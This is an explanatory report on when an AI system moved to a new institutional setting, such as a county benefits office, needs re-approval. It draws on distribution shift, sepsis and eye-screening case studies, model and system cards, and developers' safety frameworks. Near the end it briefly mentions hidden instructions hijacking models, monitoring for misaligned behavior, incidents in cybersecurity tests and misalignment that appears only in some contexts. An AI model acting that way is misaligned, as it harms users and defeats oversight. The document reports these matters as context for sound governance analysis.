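# When an AI system moves to a new institutional setting: what should trigger re-approval

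## What an approval covers and what changes when a system moves

An approval is a decision by a developer, a customer or a regulator that people may use an AI system under stated conditions. An organization that adopts a system usually approves it for particular users and tasks, with particular safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful behavior or use, such as filters or human review. Systems often remain in use after these circumstances change. For example, a company turns its office assistant into a consumer app, or a military network adopts a model that civilians already use. Redeployment means using a system approved for one deployment setting in another, with or without technical changes. The deployment setting is the institution, users, affected people, task, data, safeguards and legal authority under which the system operates. Developers' documents, contracts and government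 rules differ on whether a redeployment requires a new approval decision. A re-approval trigger is an event that does require one.

Suppose a county government has approved a large language model for office work, and staff use it to draft emails and summarize meetings. The vendor then offers the same product, with no retraining of the model, to the county's benefits agency, where caseworkers would use it to check pay slips, look up eligibility rules and write to families about their food aid.

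Real projects come close to this. Claude, made by Anthropic, is a general-purpose model, so it can perform many tasks and fit into many systems. Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that builds technology for public services, announced Claude-based tools for caseworkers in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-aid program. It intends for other states and counties to adapt them. Roughly 36 million Americans receive food assistance (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*).

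The county cleared a system, which is a model (the trained network) together with its instructions, tools, filters, interface and human procedures. At the benefits agency the model would stay the same but most of the rest would change, because the product would need new instructions and a connection to case files, and a different person would read its output. The developer decided to release the model, and the county separately decided that its office system was fit for office work, but nobody has yet decided anything about the benefits system. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, make the same distinction for outside evaluators, who can check a model before release, a product built on it, a deployment in a specific setting, or the system once in use. They note that one model may both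 draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening needs an independent evaluation.

### The parts of an approval

Written out in full, an approval has an object, a scope, evidence, conditions and an owner.

An approval covers what the reviewers examined. Kalkar and colleagues want the record to name the version, the components and the material integrations, along with anything the reviewers left out. They would attach a finding to a defined service or decision process, never to a developer or a model family in the abstract. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example in which a company called RobotCorp, which runs a coding agent on Google's Gemini 2.5, vouches for its own configured instance but not for the model as supplied. This describes RobotCorp's responsibility accurately, but the company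 still relies on a model it does not control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that outside suppliers may update a model without the system owner's say. After such an update, the system is no longer the one that was examined, even though the paperwork is unchanged.

The scope is the use that the approval allows. For the county, it might be "drafting and summarizing internal documents, by county staff". Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that evidence for a bounded use should permit only that use. In their example, evidence that a model can draft messages for a clinician to review does not establish that it can safely advise patients by itself.

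An argument has to connect the evidence to the scope of the approval. Safety engineers set out this connection in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and operating context. Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims (what someone asserts), evidence (test results and other facts) and the argument that links the two. In the county's case, the claim might be that summaries are accurate enough for internal use, and the evidence might be a test on old meeting notes. After the move to the benefits agency, the test results are still true, but the argument fails because accuracy on meeting notes is weak evidence of accuracy on pay slips.

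Conditions and ownership are easiest to see in computer security, where US agencies have long had a standard form for them. NIST, the US standards institute, sets it out in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). A named official reviews the file and either accepts or refuses the risk. The decision document records the terms, such as a cap on the number of users or extra logging, along with an end date or review schedule and any events that may reopen the decision. Ownership matters in a redeployment because the official who accepted the risk did so for one organization, and the receiving organization's official has not accepted it. The Australian Government's *AI use case impact assessment* rules attach ownership to the use instead of the software, so each use covered by the policy is registered with its own accountable owner. Mukundan and colleagues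 would also record the name of whoever can suspend the system.

### What can change while the model stays the same

In 2019, fairness researchers described the underlying problem and called it the "portability trap". *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) explains the trap as the failure to see how an algorithmic solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. The changes for a redeployed AI system fall under eight headings.

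| What changes | Setting | Example, with the same model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Consumer | A research assistant for a firm's analysts opens to the public as an app. |
| Affected people | Enterprise | A bank's memo-writing assistant starts drafting replies to customers who have missed payments. |
| Decision that depends on the output | Government | A tool that summarized case files starts flagging payments to hold. |
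| Data | Consumer | A chat app that answered general questions starts reading its users' medical records. |
| Safeguards | Defense | A unit runs the model on a closed network, out of reach of the developer's misuse monitoring. |
| Tools and autonomy | Enterprise | A coding assistant that suggested changes gains permission to submit them. |
| Human oversight | Government | A clerk who read every outgoing letter now reads a sample. |
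| Legal authority | Defense | A payroll office's assistant moves to an intelligence unit, where different rules govern it. |

In practice, several of these change together. According to Anthropic, Maryland residents will use a Claude assistant to apply for food aid, Medicaid and other benefits, while caseworkers use Claude to verify documents and validate eligibility. Moving from the first use to the second changes the users, the affected people and the decision at once. Residents can see the assistant's answers and question them, but an applicant whose documents the model misreads may never learn that a model was involved. Even a move between two agencies doing the same job changes something. Code for America's first tool uses federal, state and county policies to answer questions, and the state and county policies would be different in a second state.

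The decision that depends on the system's output probably deserves the most attention, because it determines how much harm an error can do. Michigan's health department has an AI tool that helps staff review SNAP cases line by line before benefits are paid, according to Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A wrong flag at that point could delay a family's food money, while a clumsy meeting summary wastes only a few minutes. A tool that catches real mistakes could also spare a family an underpayment. Advocates quoted in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) see little evidence of safeguards around such systems.

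Human oversight can change without anyone rewriting a procedure. Robles (2026) reports in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* that officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) say AI will not replace the people who process veterans' claims. Democrats in Congress still worry about staffing levels, and one of them, Nikki Budzinski, says some employees report getting incorrect information from the claims technology. If fewer people check more cases, human review becomes a much weaker safeguard.

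### Four kinds of trigger

Rules can reopen an approval because of one or more of four triggers, which are a change to the system, a change of use, an incident, and the passage of time. NIST's framework includes all four. New software or hardware can reopen a security decision, and so can a new mission or business function, a breach, or reaching the approval's end date. NIST also lists a new authorizing official and new laws, which fit less neatly but belong best under change of use, since they alter the authority under which the system runs. Some events fit two categories, as when connecting the county's model to case files changes both the system and what people can do with it.

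Redeployment is mainly a change of use, which is easy to miss under rules triggered by changes to the system. A software update leaves traces such as a version number and a vendor notice, but a change of use may involve only new logins for another department. General-purpose models make this worse, because an approval for "general use" sets no limits, so whatever staff do next appears to be already approved.

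The VA gives staff two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which clinicians in its hospitals use for clinical work although neither was designed specifically for it. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found 135 prompts in an internal sharing application, 79 of them clinical. In a sample from staff, the most common clinical uses were drafting clinical notes and summarizing patient care. The VA had not classed either tool as a "high-impact" use, the federal label that brings extra safety requirements. It had given that label to a purpose-built tool with similar functions for writing up patient visits, which therefore required testing before deployment and human oversight.

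The VA supported this clinical use. It allowed patient information in both tools and ran training sessions on clinical uses, so no single date marks the change from office tool to clinical tool. VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed the individual user's responsibility. *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (Nextgov, 2026) reports an official's statement that clinicians use AI only as support and that staff always make the decisions about care. This defense is weaker because the VA did not accept human oversight alone for the purpose-built tool, for which it also required testing. The department has since agreed to the inspector general's recommendation to evaluate the chat tools as high-impact.

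Incident triggers would not have made up for the missing review. The VA had no way to tag notes that AI had helped to write, so it could not readily detect a pattern of errors in them. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations that deploy AI agents, states the general rule that an absence of incidents is informative only where a failure could have been detected. Time limits are a better backstop because they do not depend on anyone noticing a failure. The Australian Government requires agencies to review high-risk uses at least every 12 months, though a bad redeployment can still run for most of a year before its review.

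Some rules directly address changes in how a system is used. Australian agencies must recheck an assessment after a material change in a use's "scope, usage or operation", and a use that began outside the policy can fall under it later. Under EU law, the test is whether the system's intended purpose has changed, and *Update Opacity* (2026) lists a switch from decision support to automated decision as a change of that kind. Under NIST's trigger for new missions, a change counts as significant only if it is likely to affect security or privacy. That trigger may therefore miss a model that gives caseworkers wrong answers about eligibility on a secure network.

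### Notification, partial reassessment and full re-approval

A trigger does not always require full re-approval. The lightest response is notification, in which the owner of the approval learns of the change and may let the approval stand. Notification would be enough if the county hired ten more clerks for the same office work. Partial reassessment means testing and analyzing what has changed and keeping the rest of the evidence, once someone has checked that it is current and still applies. Full re-approval treats the system as new and examines everything again. NIST allows the same range of responses in security, from updating the plans to a review as comprehensive as the original, and encourages agencies to reuse as much earlier work as they can.

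How much testing to repeat is a separate question from who decides. A partial reassessment can still end in a wholly new decision, and for a redeployment it usually should. *AI-GRACE* lets teams reuse assessments across uses but adds that reuse does not transfer authorization, and that any expansion requires a new decision. NIST has a procedure built on this idea. When one agency wants to use a system that another has authorized, an official at the second agency reads the existing file and considers how old the results are, whether the environment differs and how sensitive the new information is. Reusing the file saves the second agency most of the work. Its official can ask for more tests or controls, and then signs an "authorization to use", taking on the same responsibility as the official who signed first.

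Aviation offers a sensible default for choosing between the levels. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that under DO-330, the standard for qualifying software tools used in aircraft certification, a tool that moves to a new operating environment needs no requalification if the applicant shows that the environment is equivalent and the tool's operational requirements still apply. Whoever wants to skip the review must make that case. A neighboring county's clerks, doing the same office work under the same rules, could probably do so. The benefits agency could not, though it might well keep the vendor's security evidence and test only how the system handles real cases.

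In a planned redeployment, the new use can wait until re-approval is decided. The choice is harder when the system is already at work in its new setting, because stopping it also has drawbacks, so *AI-GRACE* allows for narrowing the activity as well as suspending it.

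## Why test results from one setting may not hold in another

A test score is an average over the cases in the test. The county's score on old meeting notes would hold for the benefits agency's pay slips, rent receipts and letters only if the assistant had the same error rate on those documents.

A little notation makes this exact. Call an input x and the correct answer for it y. Every setting has its own joint distribution, P(x, y), which is the probability of meeting each combination of input and correct answer there. Write f(x) for the system's output, and L for the cost of giving that output when the correct answer is y. The average cost of using the system is then

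R = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over every combination of x and y. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is simply the error rate. Updating the model changes f. A redeployment can leave f untouched and still raise R, because the new institution brings its own P and often its own L. Statisticians call a change in P a distribution shift.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

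In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Suppose a system reads typed pay slips correctly 98% of the time and phone photographs of pay slips 70% of the time. An office where 90% of the slips are typed and the rest are photographs would measure its accuracy at about 95%. At an office where 80% are photographs, the same system would be right about 76% of the time.

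The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because guidance software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4 received inputs outside its old limits. The software included a routine that served no purpose after lift-off but ran for about 40 seconds of flight anyway. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and a value calculated from that speed became too large for the routine's 16-bit number format. The backup guidance unit shut down, and the main unit, which ran the same software, shut down within a tenth of a second. The rocket veered off course and exploded. The supplier had tested the unit against environmental stresses beyond those it expected on Ariane 5, but nobody had tested it on the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's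 specification. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

Language models usually produce fluent answers even when given unfamiliar documents, so staff may not notice that the answers have become worse.

A second kind of shift, often called prevalence shift, is a change in how common the outcome is. P(y) changes, but positive and negative cases each look the same as before. An agency that checks every application for errors will see fewer errors per hundred files than one that checks only suspicious applications.

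In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. A household with a given income and rent might qualify for a benefit in one state but not in another. A model that had learned the first state's rules perfectly would be wrong about that household in the second state.

Some of these shifts are easier to detect than others. Staff can spot many covariate shifts by comparing the new documents with the old ones, without knowing the correct answers. Concept shift may leave the documents looking the same, so staff can find it only by working out the correct answers for some cases in the new setting and comparing them with the system's output.

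### What a flag is worth when cases are rare

Prevalence shift matters most for systems that flag cases, such as payments to hold or patients to examine. Two common measures of such a system are its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of negative cases it leaves alone. The person who receives a flag needs to know something else, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are right:

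PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table works this out for an imaginary system with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Per 10,000 cases | 10% are positive | 0.5% are positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 1,000 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 45 |
| False flags | 450 | about 498 |
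| Share of flags that are right | about 67% | about 8% |

A vendor could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to both customers, yet two in three flags would be correct at the first and only one in twelve at the second. Staff at the first would have reason to take each flag seriously, but those at the second may start to dismiss them all after seeing so many false alarms. That would weaken human review where the system depends on it most.

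Real screening data show the same effect. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Sight-threatening disease was present in 10.1% of the gradable photographs, and 67.9% of the system's flags for it were right. The most severe forms of retinopathy were present in only 3.7%, and 50.7% of the flags for them were right, even though the system's sensitivity and specificity were slightly higher for those forms.

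The formula is valid only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new setting. Experience with a widely used hospital model suggests that they often change.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Epic had developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

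In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, though it sent alerts for nearly one patient in five. An alert had a 12% chance of being right, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

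Much of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores produced after clinicians had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. The Michigan result therefore does not isolate the effect of moving the model to a new hospital, because the definition of sepsis changed along with the patients. Still, Epic's figures could be accurate and of no use to a hospital that wants a warning before its own doctors notice the illness.

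Later tests of this first version at other hospitals gave AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in 2022. It trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

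*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The second version performed better, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

Large differences between hospitals remained, however. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to send an alert at any score above 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set the threshold at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would catch fewer cases. The share of alerts that were correct also varied. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth in Cleveland as at Michigan. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity there as at Michigan, about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct. In fact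 20% were, compared with 13% at Michigan, because the model flagged a much smaller share of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that Michigan's patients had more complex illnesses and more often developed sepsis after admission, which is harder to predict.

Hospital routine also affected the results. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell in this period, compared with 10% at Emory. How quickly a hospital draws and tests blood partly determines which patients the model can protect, even though it is not part of the model.

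All four health systems had tuned the second version on their own records, so the study does not show how it would perform without tuning. Tuning might also make a model harder to move again. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, a research review, warns that strong results at one hospital may depend on patterns specific to that site. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to run its own validation. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

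### Accurate eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's retinal screening system shows that moving a system to a new setting can cause problems even when its diagnoses remain accurate. The system identified diabetic eye disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory, and Google held a CE mark, a European clearance that also covered Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven Thai clinics.

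The developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject poor ones. At the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections added delays, and one nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours. The system also had benefits. Emma Beede, who worked on the study, described a nurse who screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

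The research team responded by having eye specialists review rejected images alongside the patients' records, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Previously, every patient with a rejected image was referred automatically, so the change spared some people an unnecessary trip.

Newer evidence mostly favors the system. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the same images. Brant and colleagues checked the system in India after it had screened about 600,000 people there. In their sample, it caught 97.0% of the most severe cases and classed the rest as moderate disease, so those patients still received referrals.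 A model can still work well in a new country, though India was less of a change for this system because its training data included images from Indian hospitals.

The Indian accuracy figures cover only photographs that were clear enough to grade. The system rejected 20.9% of photographs as too unclear to grade for retinopathy, while human graders rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the system rejected about a third. A clinic with many elderly patients would need to know the rejection rate as well as the accuracy, since each rejection means another appointment or more work for a specialist.

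### The same language model with different users

Language models are more exposed to a change of users because the users write the inputs. Bean and colleagues measured this in a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and gave them directly to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then asked 1,298 members of the public to handle the scenarios, some with one of these models and others with any other method, usually a search engine.

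Tested alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Participants without a chatbot did better, at more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The models chose the right next step, such as calling a doctor, in about 56% of scenarios when tested alone and about 44% when people used them. Chatbot users were no better at this decision than the control group, according to *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024).

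The participants tended to give information a little at a time, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion. Small differences in wording also affected the model's advice. One person described the sudden onset of "the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised seeking immediate care. Another, given a description of the same kind of brain bleed, wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model suggested resting in a dark room.

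The decisions were simulated and the models date from late 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. The reason for the gap is more likely to last. The models identified nearly every condition when they had the full scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* traces the problem to how tests present a case. A written scenario lays out the relevant facts in order, whereas a doctor normally has to gather them by taking the patient's history. The paper cites an old study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the history alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that starts from a finished case description skips history-taking, which a member of the public using a chatbot has to do without training.

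Users with medical training have had mixed results with language models. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial in which 68 medical students diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly with a model and 32.4% without one. But a 2024 trial with 50 physicians found no significant improvement from access to a model, even though the model did well alone. Because the tasks differed, the two trials do not show that students benefit more than doctors, but they suggest that a model's score alone is a poor guide to how well a group of users will do with it.

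Instructions can also change how safely a model behaves. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in a structured test, ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined whether the test's exam-style instructions were partly responsible. The researchers gave 17 scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once with such instructions and once as messages a patient might write. The models recommended the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% of the time with the patient-style messages.

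A test can therefore make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. The improvement is modest and comes from a few scenarios, and the models still chose wrongly in about three cases out of ten. The researchers also wrote the patient messages, so their test leaves out the hesitant, piecemeal conversations that caused problems in Bean and colleagues' study.

### The portability trap

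Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that even if an institution could measure all these shifts and correct for them, that would not be enough. They named this problem the portability trap and trace it to computer science's habit of prizing code that people can reuse anywhere. Machine learning sorts problems by type of task, so predicting who will commit another crime, default on a loan or turn out to be a bad employee looks like the same classification problem. Techniques for adapting a model to a new setting treat the move as a change in the joint distribution, which they consider too narrow to capture a change of social context.

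Their main example is a tool that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its designers might promise that, with certain cutoffs for low, medium and high risk, racial disparities in treatment will stay below some limit. But judges follow such recommendations only some of the time, and may depart from them more often for some defendants than for others. The promise then fails, even though the tool's scores haven't changed. Two courts with identical defendants and scores could therefore jail different people.

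The harm an error causes also depends on the institution. Wrongly passing a weak applicant through a résumé screen wastes an employer's interview, while wrongly rating a defendant as dangerous can keep that person in jail. In the notation above, L has changed, and a cutoff that was sensible for the employer may be indefensible when a court uses it.

The equation can arguably include judges and costs if f stands for the whole procedure and L for the local costs. Selbst and colleagues accept that designers can build parts of a court into their model, but they point out that the resulting system is made for that court and no longer transfers to another. Their argument is strongest for decisions about fairness and weaker for tasks whose correct answer does not depend on the institution, such as reading the amount printed on a pay slip, which is the same in every county.

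### What broad testing carries over

Developers train general-purpose models on far more varied material than a hospital's records and test them on many subjects and kinds of task. It is reasonable to think that such models will receive fewer truly unfamiliar inputs than Epic's sepsis model did, and that the setting therefore matters less.

Some test results still apply when a model moves to a new setting. Broad tests are good evidence of what a model can do, so a benefits agency does not need to establish again that the model can read English or add up a column of figures. Evidence of faults also carries over. If a model invents sources when it lacks information, any office that asks it for sources should expect the same. A model that can help with a dangerous task in a laboratory test keeps that ability in a new institution, although safeguards there may block its use.

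A good overall score is weaker evidence of how a model will do on any particular job. A model could score 95% across a hundred equally weighted tasks and only 60% on the one the agency needs. A general benchmark also can't provide facts specific to the agency, such as how many of its applications contain errors, how its state defines income, and whether its caseworkers have time to check a flag. The models Bean and colleagues tested had excellent scores on the scenarios, but those scores did not predict the results the public would get from using them.

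Generality also makes it harder to know where the evidence stops applying. The Inquiry Board on Ariane 5 wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits. Google's eye-screening system has a crude limit because it rejects images it cannot read well. These rejections frustrated the Thai nurses but let them know when the system could not help. A general-purpose model has no such limit unless somebody adds one, and it may answer a vague message about a headache as readily as a complete case history.

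Better models could narrow the gap between test and use by asking for missing facts before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests this behavior in several models, with and without a short added instruction. When the behavior depends on the instruction, it belongs to the system and not to the model alone, so an agency that uses the same model without the instruction cannot rely on results from tests that included it.

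## Model cards, system cards and developers' safety frameworks

An institution about to receive a model usually starts with what the developer has published about it. The county's benefits agency would want to know which tests the model was given and whether the developer will retest it when the users or the work change.

### What a model card records

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed that developers publish a short, standard document with each trained model so that people could compare models before choosing one. One of the document's nine sections covers intended use. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), this section names the main users and uses, along with out-of-scope uses that people could easily confuse with them. A card for the county's assistant might list summarizing internal documents as an intended use and checking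 proof of income as out of scope. The benefits agency would then know that the developer had not intended the model for the agency's proposed use.

A model card also breaks down test results by group and by combinations of groups, for example for older women as well as for women and for older people. This helps a receiving institution because its mix of cases will differ from the developer's. The institution can calculate its expected error rate by multiplying each group's error rate by that group's share of its cases and adding the results. In the earlier pay-slip example, an office that receives mostly photographs could have predicted its lower accuracy from separate figures for typed slips and photographs, but not from the overall score. The calculation works only if the card reports results for the groups that matter locally and the error rate within each group stays the same after the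 move.

Many cards contain much less than this. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 model cards, found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections that developers had filled in. Disclaimers, such as a warning against using the model as a clinical diagnostic tool, appeared in 11.6% of completed limitations sections overall and 89.2% among the top 100 cards. Such a warning is useful to a hospital that reads it, but a hospital can use the model without reading the card.

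The format also predates general-purpose models. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that it has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. For documentation that covers a whole AI service, *EvalCards* finds that readers need a way to separate evidence about the model from properties of the service around it. Someone planning a redeployment needs that separation because the service may change while the model stays the same.

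### The system cards of 2026

Developers of the most capable models now publish much longer documents, called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is about 210 pages long. Its subjects include dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse, the model's own tendencies to misbehave, and performance on professional work. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

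Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for individuals and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Each section of the card states which configuration Anthropic tested, so a buyer can check whether a result applies to the version they are being offered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November.

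Anthropic already varies safeguards by user without changing the model. But it sorts users by how much harm they could do with biology or hacking. This is of little help to a benefits agency, because a caseworker deciding on food aid and a novelist would both normally get Fable.

Some results in the September card depend on the product around the model. Safety instructions on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved how the model handled harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations. An agency that builds its own tool on the model, with its own instructions, should not count on that improvement. Anthropic also tested whether hidden instructions in outside material could hijack the model, with separate tests for coding, computer use and web browsing. A weakness in one of these uses may not appear in another.

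The card also reports that when Anthropic asked people to try to plan biological and chemical attacks with the model's help, those who knew how to challenge its recommendations caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry the errors forward. The testers generally used a version without the usual safeguards, on tasks far from office work, so the results are weak evidence of error rates among caseworkers. But they fit the medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which members of the public got much worse results with the models than the models got alone. Anthropic writes in the 5.2 card that teams in a similar exercise had operational problems that may have come from particular products and tools (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

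Anthropic sells a government version of Claude, Claude Gov, to national security customers, but the September card's table of contents lists no section for a government or defense version. These customers can start with the published results for Fable and Mythos, but would still need to know how the government version's training, instructions and safeguards differ.

OpenAI's evidence on its GPT-6 Astra model is also tied to particular settings. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks in Codex, its coding tool, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model. These tasks are a good sample of work inside OpenAI but not of work in a benefits office. According to the system card, OpenAI also monitors for misaligned behavior (actions that depart from what the model's developers and users want) whenever outside customers use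 Astra with tools. A customer using the same model on a closed network that OpenAI could not monitor would lack that protection unless someone installed an equivalent.

Access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities is also narrower. OpenAI planned to start with a group of testers, then widen access for defensive work. Google limits a cybersecurity model, Flash Cyber, to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Google's general documentation has tended to be shorter. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, it published a brief model card and a separate report on severe risks. The card lists several ways to access the model, including the Gemini app and Google Cloud, but does not give separate benchmark results for each.

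### What makes a developer assess a model again

System cards record assessments, but the rules for when to start one are mostly in developers' safety frameworks, their policies on the most severe risks. Critics sometimes say that the triggers in these frameworks depend on a model's capability and ignore where people use it. This is mostly right, though each of the three largest developers has some exceptions.

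Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. Anthropic must also publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either through misalignment or by automating AI research. Both triggers depend mainly on the model, so providing an old model to a new kind of customer would set off neither.

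Anthropic also reviews its models on a schedule. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its publicly deployed models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. A report may cover changes in how customers use a model even if the model is the same. It must also describe noteworthy changes to safeguards, but a customer could work under the changed safeguards for months before the next report appears.

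The policy comes closest to a setting-based trigger in its table of "capability or usage" thresholds. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to sabotage their users' work in a way that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies and later, perhaps, in government. An unchanged model could therefore meet the threshold because an institution gave it more access. A system in a military command network might qualify, but one in a county benefits office is very unlikely to, however much it could harm local families. If a system does qualify, Anthropic says it will describe the risk and its monitoring in its Risk Reports, but it does not promise a separate approval for the new institution.

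Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also check that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A major deal with a new customer can therefore prompt a review, but the review covers only the catastrophic risks in the policy. A system that wrongly cut off thousands of food-aid payments could fully comply with the policy. Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere, including in its usage policy.

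An incident can also change the assessment. The September system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from Anthropic's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. Section titles in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, show that the company also considers misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and accepts that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. That is a good reason to reassess a model when it enters an unfamiliar institution, though the policy does not make such a move a trigger.

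OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards before release. This is a pure capability trigger because the decision depended on what the model could do with suitable tools and access.

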